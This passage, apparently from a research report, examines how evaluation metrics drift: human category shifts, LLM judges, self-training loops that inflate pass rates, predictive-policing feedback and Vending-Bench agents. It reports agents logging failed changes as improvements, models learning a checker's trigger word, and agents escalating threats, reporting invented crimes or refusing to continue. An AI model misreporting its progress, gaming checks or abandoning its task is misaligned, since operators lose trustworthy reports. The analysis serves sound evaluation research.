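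Range-frequency theory predicts that if the range stretches at the blue end while blue dots become rarer, an ambiguous dot keeps roughly the same relative position, so the boundary for calling a dot blue should not move. Levari tested this in a 2022 follow-up. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that stretching the range reduced or eliminated the shift in the boundary. They add that the theory does not specify whether the change in people's categories lasts or depends only on the cases around them at the time.

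A second explanation is that the last few cases and answers affect the next answer. Stewart and Brown (2004), in *Sequence Effects in the Categorization of Tones Varying in Frequency*, had people sort ten tones into two categories and found that tones up to two trials back affected the current answer. An ambiguous dot tends to look bluer right after a very purple one. As blue dots become rare, more dots follow a purple one, so ambiguous dots look bluer on average. These effects occur even when the mix of dots is constant, and a model of them based on data from people who saw a constant mix can predict how far the boundary moves when the mix changes.

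A tendency to repeat one's last answer counteracts these shifts, because most recent answers are "not blue". That may be why Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, found smaller shifts in older people than in younger ones, for both colours and ethical judgements. In their model, part of the difference came from older people repeating their previous answer more often.

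The two explanations are hard to separate with existing data. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, replicated the colour shift in two experiments. It found that range-frequency theory and a model of how observers adjust their threshold could both predict the shift's size and timing. Both explanations may be partly right, since *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) describes earlier work in which the range of colours and the preceding colours biased judgements independently.

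Either explanation makes it harder to check for drift by having reviewers rescore old cases. A batch of only early cases would recreate the early mix, and reviewers might return to their early standard. Mixing the old cases into the current stream would avoid this.

The effect also seems to depend on what is being judged, which neither explanation predicts. In a 2022 study that Devine led, 419 young women judged images of women's bodies, and as thin bodies became more common, the women became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. Albrecht and Spektor write that this shift occurs for women's bodies but not for men's, and take it as a sign that social expectations shape the effect. That contrast is too simple, because men's standards also moved, but on a different dimension. According to its title, the 2024 study they cite found that muscular bodies, but not thin ones, biased young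 men's judgements.

The finding about women is uncertain. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns published psychology experiments, repeated the study in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant shift (p = 0.26). It blames the design, in which participants rarely saw the ambiguous bodies most likely to reveal a shift. But the original experiment had the same flaw and found an effect seven times as large, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The evidence is limited for concepts closer to those that AI systems monitor. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's idea of mental illness widened as clear symptoms became rarer, though the effects were small.

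### Feedback reverses the shift

Research on searches for rare targets had long found the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Airport screeners and radiologists, for example, become less likely to report a target when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the difference to feedback. The analysis covered 51 people who judged coloured dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it.

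Lyu and colleagues suggest that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, someone who notices they are answering "blue" less often may suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. If they get feedback, they see that more of their mistakes are false alarms, because most dots are now purple, and become stricter. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. Rarer targets led to more misses when people got feedback. Without feedback, they led to more false alarms and had no reliable effect on misses.

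Human reviewers who label content for an AI system seldom learn whether a verdict was right, because they are asked to judge cases that have no known answer. Their situation is therefore closer to the condition without feedback, in which standards widen. Professional experience may protect some of them. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint examiners who became stricter with feedback but did not shift in either direction without it. Recent training also matters. In a second experiment, which used shapes instead of colours, people who did the feedback condition first did not widen their standards afterwards.

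### Machines that minimise error

Albrecht and Spektor trained a small recurrent network to test whether a simple learning machine behaves like the students. The network, a long short-term memory model (LSTM), reads inputs in order and carries some information from each one to the next. It learned from labelled examples to sort numbers between 0 and 1, like positions on the scale from purple to blue, into a low and a high category. The first 500 training examples were evenly spread, and only 10% of the next 500 came from the upper half.

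On a balanced test, the network did equally well on both categories. On a test where high numbers were rare, it found nearly all of the common cases but only 61% of the rare ones. Almost everything it labelled as rare belonged in that category. A network that had widened the rare category as people do would have found most of the rare cases and raised many false alarms. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network favoured the common category, which is the opposite of the human effect. They got similar results with other settings.

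They attribute this to error minimisation. Suppose a borderline case looks equally typical of two categories. If the categories are equally common, either label will be wrong half the time. If one category makes up only 6% of cases, about 94 of every 100 such cases belong to the common one, so calling them all common produces the fewest mistakes. In general, choosing the rare label reduces errors only when a case is more than (1 − p)/p times as typical of the rare category as of the common one, where p is the rare category's prevalence. That ratio is 1 when p is 50% and nearly 16 when p is 6%.

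Such a rule distorts a success metric in the opposite direction from the students' judgements. Suppose the two categories have bell-shaped distributions whose centres are two standard deviations apart. If problem cases make up 50% of all cases, the rule with the fewest errors catches 84% of them and flags half of all cases, which is the correct total. If they make up 6%, it catches only 35% of them and flags about 3% of all cases. The metric would then overstate the improvement, and a system that retrained its classifier to minimise errors on recent data could declare success too early.

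The recall of 0.61 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Only about 100 of the 999 test inputs should have come from the upper half of the scale, yet the results list 161 cases in the rare category. Labels near the midpoint would produce about this surplus if they were partly random, generated from the S-shaped probability curve that Albrecht and Spektor describe. A classifier whose boundary stayed exactly at the midpoint would then also have a recall of about 0.60, because no classifier can predict the random labels. The network put about 99 cases in the rare category, almost exactly the number expected above the midpoint.

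The design also created little pressure for the network's boundary to move. An input at a given position was equally likely to belong to the rare category in both mixes, so making high numbers rarer did not change the best answer for any of them. The result is good evidence that this network did not widen the rare category, but not clear evidence that it narrowed it. The argument about minimising errors still applies wherever the cases themselves leave real doubt about the right label.

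The comparison with people also depends on what counts as feedback. Albrecht and Spektor liken the network to Levari's students because they tested it without feedback. But the network had learned its boundary from labelled examples, which resembles the feedback condition of Lyu and colleagues. People in that condition also favoured the common category.

### Language models scoring one case after another

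No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model widens or narrows a category as its instances become rare. A researcher could easily test this by showing a model the same borderline posts after a run in which half the posts were harmful and after one in which 6% were, then comparing the verdicts.

How the operator runs the judge determines whether such an effect is possible. If each case goes to the model in a separate call, with the same weights and prompt, the model retains nothing from earlier cases, so their prevalence cannot affect its verdict. A language model can therefore be steadier than a person, who remembers earlier cases. Earlier cases do reach the judge if the operator puts several in one prompt, keeps a running conversation, supplies recent cases as examples, or retrains the model on recent data.

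Judges are sensitive to what else is in the prompt. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models choosing the best response from a set were consistently biased by the order of the options. The MiniMax and Qwen judges described earlier had a similar weakness. These effects of position within a single comparison make it plausible that one case could affect the score of the next, but they don't show which way a series of mild cases would shift the judge's scores.

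A written definition in the prompt only partly determines the rule that a model applies, much as telling the students to be consistent only partly worked. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez examined how models that label text, including for toxicity, combine the definition they are given with the concept they already have. Models tended to perform better when the two were closely aligned (a partial correlation of 0.41), and the study found limits to what prompts could correct.

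### Criteria that take shape during grading

The judge's prompt itself can also change because of the cases, since people usually write the criteria and often revise them after reading some outputs. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" after studying nine practitioners who used language models in their work. The practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that agree with those grades.

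The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before seeing outputs, because some criteria depend on what the model produces. For example, a developer may not think to forbid a kind of error until a model makes it.

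In criteria drift, unlike the students' shift, the person usually knows the standard has changed and may have good reasons for changing it. The revised criterion can better describe what the person wanted all along, but it still causes a break in series if the old grades aren't updated. The practitioners who regraded earlier outputs were repairing that break, and an operator who keeps the old outputs can do the same.

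In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied the change more systematically. They asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for three tasks, first after seeing only the prompt and then after seeing a model's output. Five language models did the same. The criteria drifted in all three groups and also converged, because everyone's later criteria focused on features in the output. Experts added criteria when they noticed errors and lay users when they noticed gaps, while the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could produce criteria that fit flawed answers too closely.

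This convergence suggests how criteria might drift across versions of a system. If a team rewrites its criteria after reading each version's outputs, they will tend to target that version's most visible faults. Once a new version stops making crude factual errors, the team may start to penalise a clumsy tone, and the average score could stay level while the answers improve. Neither study followed a team long enough to test this. Models that write their own criteria might fail in the opposite way, by rewarding whatever the current version does and overlooking what it lacks.

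### One idea, rated twice by 63 researchers

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether experts' standards change between two rounds of evaluation. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, usually about three weeks apart. In each wave, every researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent human-written paper in their field. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know that one would be repeated. They scored each idea on overall quality and on eight specific qualities, such as originality and clarity, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

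The average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, which would suggest that the researchers became slightly more lenient, but the rise is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121). Only 126 of the 7,938 ratings measure the overall quality of the repeated idea, two for each researcher. Given how much individual scores varied, a study would need roughly 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size.

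The study gives firmer evidence that individual ratings are noisy. A researcher's two scores for the same idea had an agreement of 0.586, where 1 would be perfect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently called a real change of opinion. The relative weights that researchers gave the eight qualities did not change significantly. In the terms used earlier for judges, any movement was in the origin of the scale and not in the order. With ratings this noisy, however, a modest change in the weights could have gone unnoticed.

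Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to match the first set of human ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second wave. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first wave's AI ideas, but the score for the unchanged human idea rose by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's own change on the repeated idea left the second wave's AI ideas 0.16 points below the first wave's.

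Zhang and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift. The corrected estimate has a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both no gain and the full original gain of 0.29. The correction removes any drift but adds the noise in the repeated idea's score, which is considerable with only one such idea per person. When the researchers left out ideas that appeared in both waves, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which was also not significant. The raw gain still can't count as evidence of improvement, because the repeated idea's score moved by at least as much even though the idea had not changed.

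The correction also assumes that standards for human and AI ideas moved together. They may not have, because the human ideas came from published papers and scored much higher than the AI ones. After reading a dozen weaker AI ideas, a researcher might have seen the repeated human idea as better by contrast, while judging AI ideas exactly as before. The quality of the ideas just before the repeated one had no significant effect on its score, which counts against contrast within a single session. The study couldn't rule out a slower adaptation between the two waves, or familiarity with an idea the researchers had already read.

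## When a system is trained or selected on its own verdicts

A success metric can also rise without real improvement when the judge stays fixed and the answers change. Many AI systems repeatedly generate several answers to a question, have a judge accept or reject each one, and either keep the accepted answers or train to produce more like them. If the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer, this process rewards them along with the right ones, and they can make up more of the output over time. The pass rate can then rise even as a pass becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

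### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions against the dataset's correct answers. This check was not used in any prompt or in training, so the model could not learn to satisfy it.

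The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of passing answers that were correct fell from about 28% before training to at most 22% afterwards. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not inflate in this way.

Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training could have made it a more lenient judge. To check, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge score the wrong answers to a subset of 128 questions. The frozen judge accepted 65% of those written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. A panel of three models from other companies also unanimously accepted more of the wrong answers written after training (55%) than before (44%).

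Rogan and Gladen's correction for judging errors would have failed badly here. The judge initially accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. With those error rates, the formula turns the later pass rate of 94% into an estimated accuracy of 92%.

### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap follows from the earlier formula for an imperfect judge's metric. If the true accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, then

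pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the system's accuracy, a, cannot exceed 1 − a, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. In Zhou's main experiment the limit was 79 points and the gap reached 74. A judge can overrate a less accurate system by more, up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time but only 5 for one that is right 95% of the time. An operator who has only the judge's verdicts doesn't know how accurate the system is, and so doesn't know which limit applies.

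Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, accuracy on a related set of problems started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the judge slightly underrated the model. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs. The result therefore applies mainly to systems that are often wrong and have a judge that readily accepts wrong answers.

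The proposed repair makes the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. When the judge was only told to recompute the problem, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its answer first cut this to 1.2%. In a separate training run, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer and accepted only matching answers. In the audits, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

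A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. This limit helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems, far more than the same model did in the restricted format. On programming problems, the repair made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The repaired judges in the Gemma and programming experiments also had more room to reason, which may account for some of their improvement. The method needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

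### Drift or ordinary measurement error

The formula that splits a change into a shift in the mix of cases and a shift in the rule gives different answers for Zhou's result depending on how cases are grouped. If they are grouped only into right and wrong answers, the mix barely changed and the judge accepted a much larger share of wrong answers, so nearly the whole increase looks definitional. If every distinct answer is its own group, a frozen judge treats each one exactly as before, so the whole increase counts as real.

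Definitional drift is a change in how the same cases are judged, so the second account applies and a frozen judge has not drifted. Its existing errors matter more now because the system produces more of the answers that trigger them. Only an outside check on the new answers would show that the "real" gain is not a gain in correctness.

Definitional drift does occur when the loop also changes the judge. This can happen if the model being trained also serves as the judge, or if an agent can rewrite the tests that grade it. It also happens with majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. The answers treated as correct change with the model, so one that passed last week may fail today. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards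 fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising.

### Selection without training

A system can produce the same false success by choosing among its own answers. Zhou had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. When one solution per problem was picked at random, the model passed about 47% of them. When its top-rated solution was picked instead, it passed about 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

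The usual way of validating a judge, by correlating its scores with reference scores, can miss this weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5's scores for responses to 5,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, but using them to pick the best of four responses achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts drew good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The judge also gave tied scores in about two thirds of comparisons between similar responses.

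Agents that keep or discard their own changes face the problem over many cycles. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase signups. A simulator calculated signups from the site's features, but the agent was not shown the results. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes did not increase signups. In one run where the agent's own verdict decided what to keep, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104 and the next three lowered them to 91, yet the agent logged all six as improvements. Its early changes fixed obvious faults, such as unnecessary steps, while the later ones, such as adding a testimonial, only sounded helpful.

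A stronger judge that read all the files did somewhat better, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced signups, and it rejected 38% of the changes that increased them. When the researchers replaced signups with a goal that anyone could check by reading the page, the same judge accepted no unproductive changes. The experiment used three runs for each arrangement and a simulator that penalised longer, heavier pages, so the percentages would differ in other settings. Park and Choi also describe a real web service whose agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and other outside measures stayed flat or at zero.

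### Which errors a loop amplifies

Wrong verdicts don't always push training in the wrong direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the training updates produced by majority votes with those produced by correct answers on the same responses. On five models, the two kinds of update had the same average direction, within the margin of error.

They explain this by how errors add up. Each update combines what the model learns from many questions. If the mistakes on different questions are unrelated, they push the model in different directions, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The correct lessons share a direction, so their total grows in proportion to the number of questions and eventually dominates. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct labels left that direction intact, but reversing the same share by a rule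 based on response length destroyed it. The errors of Zhou's judge also shared a direction, because it favoured plausible-looking wrong answers whatever the question.

The match holds for individual updates but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a long training run. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training on correct answers still ended ahead. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority-vote training stayed stable for a model specialised in mathematics, but one general model got worse on science questions and another got worse on mathematics.

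Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their frequency. In one experiment they review, researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accept answers that contained the trigger word "python". A model trained with this checker learned to produce the trigger, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A trigger that worked only half the time gave the model too little advantage to exploit it.

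### Broken code and a steady score

A judge can also hide deterioration. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a Qwen model on 421 programming problems. One was the base model, and the other two were checkpoints, or saved versions, from further training. One checkpoint was trained with rewards from running tests and the other with rewards from a language-model judge. In the original run, less than 1% of each version's answers were invalid Python. In the repeat, the base model's rate was unchanged, but the rate was 63% for the test-trained checkpoint and 67% for the judge-trained one. Most of the invalid answers had a surplus or mismatched closing bracket.

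The judge's headline score, Pass@32, estimates how often it approves at least one of 32 attempts at a problem. For the judge-trained checkpoint, this score fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%, even though the judge could see a reference solution. The judge approved 61% of the invalid answers, so nearly every problem had an approved attempt, and much of the damage did not show up in Pass@32. When Fetanat added a bracket to about 60% of the base model's answers, Pass@32 fell by 0.24 points, while the approval rate for single answers fell from 84% to 69%.

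Fetanat could not identify the cause of the broken code because the records of the original model files and settings were incomplete. He states that the findings do not establish reward gaming. Gaming is an unlikely explanation, because the test-trained checkpoint broke almost as badly, even though invalid code could never have passed its tests, and both checkpoints had produced valid code in the original run. A fault in saving or loading the files could explain this, but so could other changes in the setup.

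### Agents that adapt to an evaluator

Establishing what a loop has learned is also hard when the evaluator is a commercial model that may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied an agent that chose among 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. An evaluator compared each answer with a baseline answer, and the agent gave more weight to strategies that won. Liu then tested whether preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another. A score of zero on the "coupling" measure meant that earlier training made no difference to the agent's final weights.

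Average coupling ranged from 0 to 1.18 across eight conditions, four of them strong and four near zero. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, coupling averaged 1.18 in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same model name and procedure. Liu attributes the change to a silent model update. But on 27 June, the same named version again produced strong coupling when accessed through another provider, so a lasting change to GPT-4o cannot explain the zeros. A temporary change or a fault at the first provider might explain them. The agent's weights would also have stayed the same if no verdicts had reached it.

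Liu first found zero coupling with an update rule that treated wins and losses equally, but the late-June runs showed strong coupling under that rule too. The comparison between evaluators is also hard to interpret, because model version, type of input and number of runs differed as well. When DeepSeek's model judged its own answers, 97% of runs showed no coupling, which could mean that its preferences were stable or that it could not tell the strategies apart. The model's preferences had almost no correlation with accuracy. The audit gives good reason to record which evaluator was in use and when, but it doesn't show how often evaluators change or whether agents' answers get worse as they adapt.

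### What an independent check can show

Running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Even a syntax check, which doesn't run the code, would have exposed the damage in Fetanat's study immediately. But valid code can still be wrong. When the judge-trained checkpoint made 128 attempts at each problem, the judge approved at least one valid answer on 67% of problems, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 28%.

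Tests have errors of their own. One of Fetanat's two problem sets, MBPP, didn't tell the model what to name its function, although the tests required a particular name. Supplying the names in a separate run raised the base model's success rate on that set from 12% to 79%. Tests can also accept bad code. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attack found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Formal proof checkers have a similar limit, since they confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

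A check also becomes less informative once a system trains on it, because the system can learn the check's errors. Zhou's hidden check avoided this because it was not used in training. Mixing a trusted check into the rewards can help, but it may have to be used often. In the experiments with trigger words, a trusted check every ten steps only delayed the damage in the milder cases. It took a check every two steps to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

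Even an accurate outside measure may count the wrong thing. Park and Choi's simulator rewarded the agent for removing email verification because signups went up. The stronger judge had rejected that change because it would only add unverified accounts, and an operator who wanted genuine users would probably have agreed.

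## How a misread trend leads to escalating action

A moderation system whose judge has become stricter may remove more posts for no good reason. The error can grow if the system repeatedly compares the metric with a target, acts more aggressively when it misses the target, and then measures again with a rule that has changed again.

A changing definition leads to open-ended escalation only when three conditions hold. First, the definition keeps changing, or depends on the current mix of cases, so that the gap between the metric and its target persists. Second, the action continues or grows for as long as the gap lasts, without a cap. Third, nobody checks the metric against evidence from outside the system. People can fall into the same loop without software, for example when they search for a new cause of rising autism counts that partly reflect broader diagnosis.

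### A model of the loop

Suppose case severity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Cases above a threshold of 2 count as harmful. At first, 2.28% of cases are harmful, and the target is 1%. Each round of action lowers the mean by 0.5. If the threshold stays at 2, one round meets the target, because only 0.62% of cases are still above it.

Now suppose the threshold follows the cases down by a fraction f of each fall in the mean, much as students widened their idea of "blue" when blue dots became rare. The metric depends only on the distance between the threshold and the mean. That distance starts at 2, grows by 0.5 × (1 − f) per round, and has to reach 2.326 for the metric to fall to 1%. The number of rounds needed is therefore

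0.326 / (0.5 × (1 − f)) ≈ 0.65 / (1 − f), rounded up.

| Fraction f | Rounds needed | Final threshold | Final metric | Cases still above the original threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.62% | 0.13% |
| 0.9 | 7 | −1.15 | 0.94% | about 2 in 100 million |
| 1 | never reaches target | keeps falling | 2.28% | approaches zero |

When f is 0.9, the first round solves the problem by the original standard, but the system carries out six more. By the end, its threshold is so low that 87% of the original cases would have counted as harmful. The metric falls throughout, from 2.28% to 2.02% after the first round and 1.79% after the second. An operator would see slow progress and could reasonably conclude that the action works but is too weak. If f is above 1, the metric rises after each successful round. At f = 1.2, it rises from 2.28% to 2.87% and then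 3.59%.

Stronger action doesn't solve this. If each round is twice as strong as the one before, the system with f = 0.9 reaches its target in three rounds instead of seven, but the total fall in severity is the same 3.5. With f = 1, the system never reaches the target, and by the tenth round it is acting 512 times as hard as in the first. Capping the strength of the action would limit the damage but wouldn't correct the metric. Rescoring the original cases would expose the error.

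A single change in the rule has a limited effect. If a judge upgrade lowers the threshold once, from 2 to 1.5, the metric jumps to 6.7% and the system needs two rounds instead of one, but then it stops. Repeated upgrades in the same direction could keep the loop going. In the model, every round works equally well. Real interventions often have diminishing returns, which would make the loop longer, and they usually have side effects that the model leaves out.

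### Alerts for the worst 1%

Some systems define an alert as a case in the worst 1%, with the threshold recalculated from current data. This is the limiting case of f = 1, because the threshold moves exactly as far as the cases do. A target of 0.5% would be impossible to reach, however much the cases improved.

A target of 1% would always be met, however bad the cases became. If average severity rose by one standard deviation, the share of cases above the original cutoff would go from 1% to about 9%, but the metric would still be 1%. The same rule can therefore cause endless action or none, depending on the target. Calculating the percentile once, from a baseline period, avoids this because the cutoff stays fixed.

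Ranking cases is still a reasonable way to allocate limited staff. The policing simulation in *FairSense* (2025), for example, sends extra police to the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime. This rule helps decide where to look first, but it flags 50 locations whether crime is rising or falling.

### Stopping too early

The opposite error occurs when the rule drifts towards the common category, so that borderline cases stop counting as harmful. Retraining a classifier to minimise errors can cause this drift as problem cases become rare.

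In the same model, suppose each round lowers the mean by only 0.1. With a fixed threshold, the system takes four rounds to reach the 1% target. If the threshold instead rises by 0.1 per round, the metric falls to 0.82% after two rounds and the system stops, although 1.39% of cases are still harmful by the original standard. If the threshold rose from 2 to 2.33, the metric would meet the target without any action.

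If a system stops acting because it wrongly concludes that it has succeeded, the mistake may be harder to notice than escalation. Escalation creates costs and complaints, which give people a reason to check the metric. Stopping creates no such signal, and if the system collects data only while acting, it also stops collecting the evidence that could show its mistake.

### Patrols and the crimes they record

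Predictive policing is an older and much-studied example of a feedback loop. Software forecasts crime from past records, police patrol the places it selects, and the crimes they find go into the records. More patrols raise the chance that an offence is recorded, which is the D in the formula that splits a metric's change into real and definitional parts. The patrols therefore change the applied scoring rule even though the legal definition of a crime stays the same. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) give each simulated officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so one officer detects half the crimes and three detect 87.5%.

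In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) brought the problem to wide attention. They applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a policing software company, to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates of drug use were roughly the same for both groups. To simulate feedback, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those places.

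The 20% was an assumption, and the study did not observe actual patrols. It also did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police department, as The Markup (2021) points out. PredPol told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, that it avoided drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That defence assumes the main point, that the loop depends on how much of the data comes from police activity.

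Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically why the loop can run away. Suppose one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains red balls for one and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If visits find a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it only 52.4%.

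Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the second area 53.6% of patrols in the long run, which is close to the correct share. But the urn is a simplification, and when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's actual algorithm, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback with many reported crimes in the data. Their remedy is to discount discovered crimes according to how often police visit. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. This corrected the urn model and appeared to correct the PredPol simulation, but the analysis assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere.

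Evidence from actual patrols is more reassuring, but on a narrower question. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two methods. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but crime there was also higher, and arrests per crime did not rise.

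Mohler helped develop the algorithm. It used reported burglaries and car crimes, so the loop should have been relatively weak. The trial also switched between the two kinds of map at random from day to day, so it could not show where patrols would end up after months of following only the algorithm. A comparison with analysts also can't reveal a bias that both methods share.

Later simulations suggest the bias is not specific to one algorithm. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues that simulated police patrols with crimes placed at random. The simulation sent police to the ten top-ranked regions, and clear hotspots appeared within 48 days. No hotspots formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues note that the limit of ten regions could be as much a cause as the algorithm, since some regions had to receive police even if all were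 equally risky.

In the paper's simulation of Baltimore over 300 days, both PredPol's algorithm and older methods of mapping crime hotspots produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in seven of eight settings, and in some cases the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. According to the paper's summary, predictive policing amplified bias faster than hotspot mapping. But in five of the eight settings, one measure, the difference in average police share, changed fastest under a hotspot method that used only the past month's data.

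In the simulations by Ensign et al. and Semsar et al., the number of officers is fixed and patrols don't reduce crime. The simulations therefore show how patrols can concentrate in the wrong places, but not how a police force could keep escalating its response to a shrinking problem.

### The vending agent that reported a crime

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending-machine business with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but one of its five runs went badly wrong. The agent assumed an order had arrived when it was still on its way, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. It also believed the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days of being unable to pay the fee.

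The agent searched for emergency contacts, sent urgent emails to executives and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent called these charges unauthorised and then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "automated cyber financial crime". When prompted to continue, it refused, saying the business was dead. It still had $476 and had counted $24 as stolen, equal to 12 daily fees.

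The agent's definition of theft may not have drifted, even though it first treated the fee as a cost and later as theft. A charge to a closed business might well be improper, and the agent would probably have said so on the first day. But it was wrong to think the business had closed. Backlund and Petersson likewise attribute such failures to agents that misread their operational status. The mistaken ten-day rule is closer to a problem of definition, but nothing in the published trace shows that the agent had ever applied the correct rule. To establish drift, somebody would have to give the agent the same fee and facts early and late in the run, and find that it labelled the fee differently.

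Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a clearer example of escalation. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that had in fact arrived. The agent added each day's fee to its losses, so the problem seemed to grow, and nothing limited its threats or made it check the stock again. One outdated measurement was enough to cause this, without any change in the metric's definition. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared its business a failure, but recovered after noticing that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock.

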